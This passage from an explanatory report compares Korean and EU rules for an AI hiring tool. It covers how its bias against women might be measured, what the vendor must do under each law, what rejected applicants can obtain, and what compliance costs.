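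The choice depends on how much the vendor trusts the recruiters. If they marked women down for career breaks that had no effect on their ability to run a warehouse, the discrimination would not show up in the 62.5 per cent figures, and demographic parity would be the better way to detect it. If a larger share of the men had the required experience, the tool's results might only reflect that. The vendor could ask different recruiters to judge a sample with the career breaks removed and see whether the 40 and 30 per cent figures change.

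### No pass mark in either law

Neither law specifies which measure the vendor must use or what result is good enough. Article 10 of the AI Act requires checks for bias, but *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso et al., 2026) finds that neither the Act nor its 2026 amendment sets out how to measure bias. That leaves the choice to providers, standards bodies and, ultimately, those who interpret EU discrimination law. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) criticises the same gap and warns that AI systems may perpetuate existing biases without clearer guidance.

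In Korea, the ministry left bias checks out of its questions for operators. The company itself set AI-Career's unstated limit on differences between groups.

Discrimination law sets no numerical threshold either. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), on AI in human resources, includes the EU directives on equal treatment in employment and on equality between men and women among the rules such tools must meet. Under these directives, a neutral-looking practice is indirect discrimination if it puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify it as an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women could satisfy the rule in question, a ratio of 0.89, and the EU's Court of Justice doubted that the gap was large enough. The vendor's ratio of 0.77 is worse, but a court would also consider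 the reasons for it.

The standards bodies have described the options without choosing among them. CEN-CENELEC's technical report on bias in AI, *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023*, covers demographic parity, equalized odds and other measures. *Standardised bias?*, an article about the European standards bodies, also mentions a technical specification on treating unwanted bias, but notes that technical reports and technical specifications are not standards.

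The draft standard prEN 18283 should go further, since it will set requirements for assessing and treating bias. According to DIN's summary, it covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system, and bias from the design of the algorithm. The recruiters' judgments in the vendor's test would count as data used to assess a system, so the vendor might have to examine those for bias too. The German draft edition was due in November 2026.

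The summary describes the bias as "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This phrase does not mention applicants. If the vendor specified only that qualified people should have equal chances, the 7-point gap in selection rates might not count as unwanted bias. The words "in the context of the AI Act" follow, so the drafters may have meant the law to limit what providers and deployers can specify. *Standardised bias?* examines whether standards bodies have the ability and legitimacy to settle such questions.

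Until the standard is ready, the vendor could write down its measures, limits and reasons before running the test, then report the selection rates and the results for qualified applicants, with confidence intervals. It should also decide in advance how to respond to a gap. In this example, it might find that the tool lowers scores for career breaks, remove that effect and repeat the test.

The vendor can run this test for applicants' sex, which many CVs show. For ethnic origin, it would face the same kind of privacy limits as the benefits office.

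### The vendor's combined list

The table lists the vendor's tasks. "Recommended" means the ministry advises a measure but cannot directly enforce it. The table omits privacy and discrimination laws, which already apply in both places.

| Task | Korea, since 22 January 2026 | EU, from 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether the tool falls under the rules | Binding; asking the ministry to confirm is voluntary | Binding |
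| Manage risks | Binding; the method is recommended | Binding; the draft standard will be voluntary |
| Run a quality management system | No duty | Binding; EN 18286 is voluntary and has given a presumption of conformity since 14 October 2026 |
| Describe the training data | Binding in outline, as far as technically feasible | Binding in detail |
| Test for bias | No express duty | Binding, without a set measure or limit |
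| Test accuracy and security | Recommended | Binding |
| Build controls for human oversight | Binding; the details are recommended | Binding |
| Build automatic logs | Recommended | Binding |
| Write the file and keep it | Binding, for 5 years | Binding, for 10 years |
| Give employers instructions | Recommended | Binding |
| Tell users that the product runs on AI | Binding | No separate duty for this tool; the employer must tell applicants |
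| Publish information | Binding: main safeguards, and the supervisor's name and contact details | Binding: an entry in an EU database |
| Assess the effect on people's rights | The company must "endeavour" to do it | Part of risk management |
| Show conformity | The company must "endeavour" to obtain verification or certification | Binding: self-assessment, a signed declaration and the CE mark |
| Appoint a local representative | Binding, but only for some foreign companies | Binding for every provider outside the EU |
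| Monitor the tool after launch | Recommended | Binding, with reports of serious incidents |

The vendor can do most of the engineering work once. The description of the training data, the risk register, the test reports, the override controls and the logs would serve both sets of rules. It makes sense to build them to the EU's level of detail and prepare the Korean document from the same files.

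The legal formalities overlap much less. The EU declaration, the CE mark and the database entry have no use in Korea, and a Korean certificate brings no presumption of conformity in the EU. The Korean rule on publishing the supervisor's name has no direct EU equivalent. Some shared files also need changes. The vendor should replace the Korean form's risk scores with criteria written for Article 9, since a European authority could not tell from a total of 6 out of 10 why the remaining risk is acceptable.

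Once the vendor has run the tests for the EU, giving Korean employers the same instructions, including the results for men and women, would take little extra work. The vendor may still give them less, such as a guide without those results. Korean employers could ask for the same instructions in their contracts.

### What a rejected applicant can get

Suppose two women, one in Busan and one in Lyon, each apply to a local employer that uses the tool. The tool ranks both 300th, and the recruiters read only the top 50 applications. The table shows what each woman could obtain after 2 December 2027, if the laws have not changed by then.

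| What she wants | Busan | Lyon |
|---|---|---|
| To know that AI ranked her | Only if she counts as a user | Yes, from the employer |
| An explanation | Yes, if the decision was fully automated | Yes, of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision |
| A person to review her case | Possibly, if the decision was fully automated | Yes, if the ranking effectively decided the outcome |
| Results for men and women | No general right | No general right |
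| Compensation | If she proves a legal wrong, such as discrimination | The same |

The woman in Busan is in the same position as the hospital patient, because the notice under Article 31 normally goes to the employer as the "user". But in a case study of Viewinter HR, a real video interview product, the ministry's guideline describes applicants as individual users alongside the employers' recruiters. If she had typed her answers into the vendor's own website, she could argue that she received the service and should have had notice. If the employer uploaded her CV, she probably could not. The vendor's design of its application page can therefore determine whether she has this right. If the employer had built the tool for its own hiring, Shin & Kim's summary suggests that no notice would be due, because purely internal use is exempt.

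A vendor that copied AI-Career would let the applicant ask for an explanation or a new review, and would train employers' staff once a year to handle these requests. But the vendor has no duty to do this for applicants who are not users.

Under Korean privacy law, she normally loses her right to refuse a fully automated decision if she consented to it, and job applications often include a consent box. She can still demand an explanation or ask the employer to consider further information. The employer might reply, as the benefits office could, that a person made the decision. This is true for the 50 people whose applications the recruiter read, but much less convincing for the woman who ranked 300th, because no person looked at hers.

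The EU's Court of Justice addressed a similar argument in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if someone else relies heavily on the score to decide. The woman in Lyon could use this reasoning against the ranking. If it succeeds, she can give her own view, contest the result and ask for a person to review her case, even if she agreed to the automated decision. She can do this now, without waiting for December 2027.

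She will then be able to get an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act without arguing about whether the process was automatic. She has to show that the employer based its decision partly on the tool's output, and that the decision significantly affected her in a way she considers harmful to her rights. The employer could tell her that the tool ranked her 300th mainly because of a gap in her CV, but only if the vendor had built the tool to show its reasons. Article 86 gives her no right to a new decision.

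Neither woman can easily prove discrimination, because a single ranking cannot show how the tool treats women. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else or on what criteria. But a complete refusal to give information can help establish a presumption of discrimination, which the employer must then disprove. Korea's law on equal employment for men and women also puts the burden of proof on the employer. The vendor's test report would be very useful in either court, but the women would probably need a judge or a public authority to obtain it.

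### What compliance costs

The Commission estimated the costs when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It assumed that an average high-risk system costs about €170,000 to supply and calculated three amounts:

- €6,000 to €7,000 for the supplier to meet the requirements
- €3,000 to €7,500 for the supplier to verify that it has met them
- €5,000 to €8,000 a year for the user's staff to oversee the system, where this is necessary

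The vendor's share is €9,000 to €14,500, or about 5 to 9 per cent of the cost of the system. The consultants' supporting study for the Commission gives a higher figure, €29,277, for the requirements on data, documentation, information, oversight and accuracy. A company without a quality management system would also have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

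This last item matters most for a company with 15 employees. If the vendor had to build everything from scratch, its quality management system would cost between €264,000 and €401,000 by the end of the first year, or 1.6 to 2.4 times the cost of the average system. A large software company could spread this cost over dozens of products, and many would already have a quality management system. The AI Act allows providers to scale their quality management to their size, so the vendor should be able to spend less.

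These figures led to a dispute. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank linked to ITIF in Washington, argued in 2021 that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and that a small firm with a high-risk system could face costs of up to €400,000, close to the highest set-up cost plus a year of maintenance. The researchers who conducted the Commission's study replied that the estimate wrongly treated the most expensive case as typical.

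All these figures date from the 2021 proposal, before legislators changed the text and before any standard existed. They also give little indication of what a proper bias test would cost. The consultants allowed €2,763 for the requirements on training data. If two recruiters each spent ten minutes on every one of the vendor's 1,000 applications, the work would take 333 hours and cost about €16,700 at €50 an hour. The vendor could use a smaller sample, but the confidence intervals would be wider.

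In Korea, small companies have complained more about uncertainty than about any specific cost. In December 2025, a survey of 101 AI start-ups by Startup Alliance, a Korean support organisation, found that about 98 per cent had no proper plan for complying with the AI Basic Act. Startup Alliance's co-head, Lim Jung-wook, told Reuters that founders were frustrated because key details were still unsettled. Companies answered before the ministry published the final guideline, so the share without a plan may have fallen since. The 65 questions and the completed example would help the vendor, although much of the work they describe is only recommended.

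More than a hundred civil society groups opposed the digital simplification package that the Commission proposed in November 2025, which included the delay for high-risk systems, as a rollback of people's rights. A weakness in the cost studies supports their position, because the figures for companies leave out losses to people whom a system treats wrongly. In the vendor's test, 90 qualified men and 45 qualified women missed the shortlist. An employer could read 135 more applications in a few days, which would cost far less than a quality management system.
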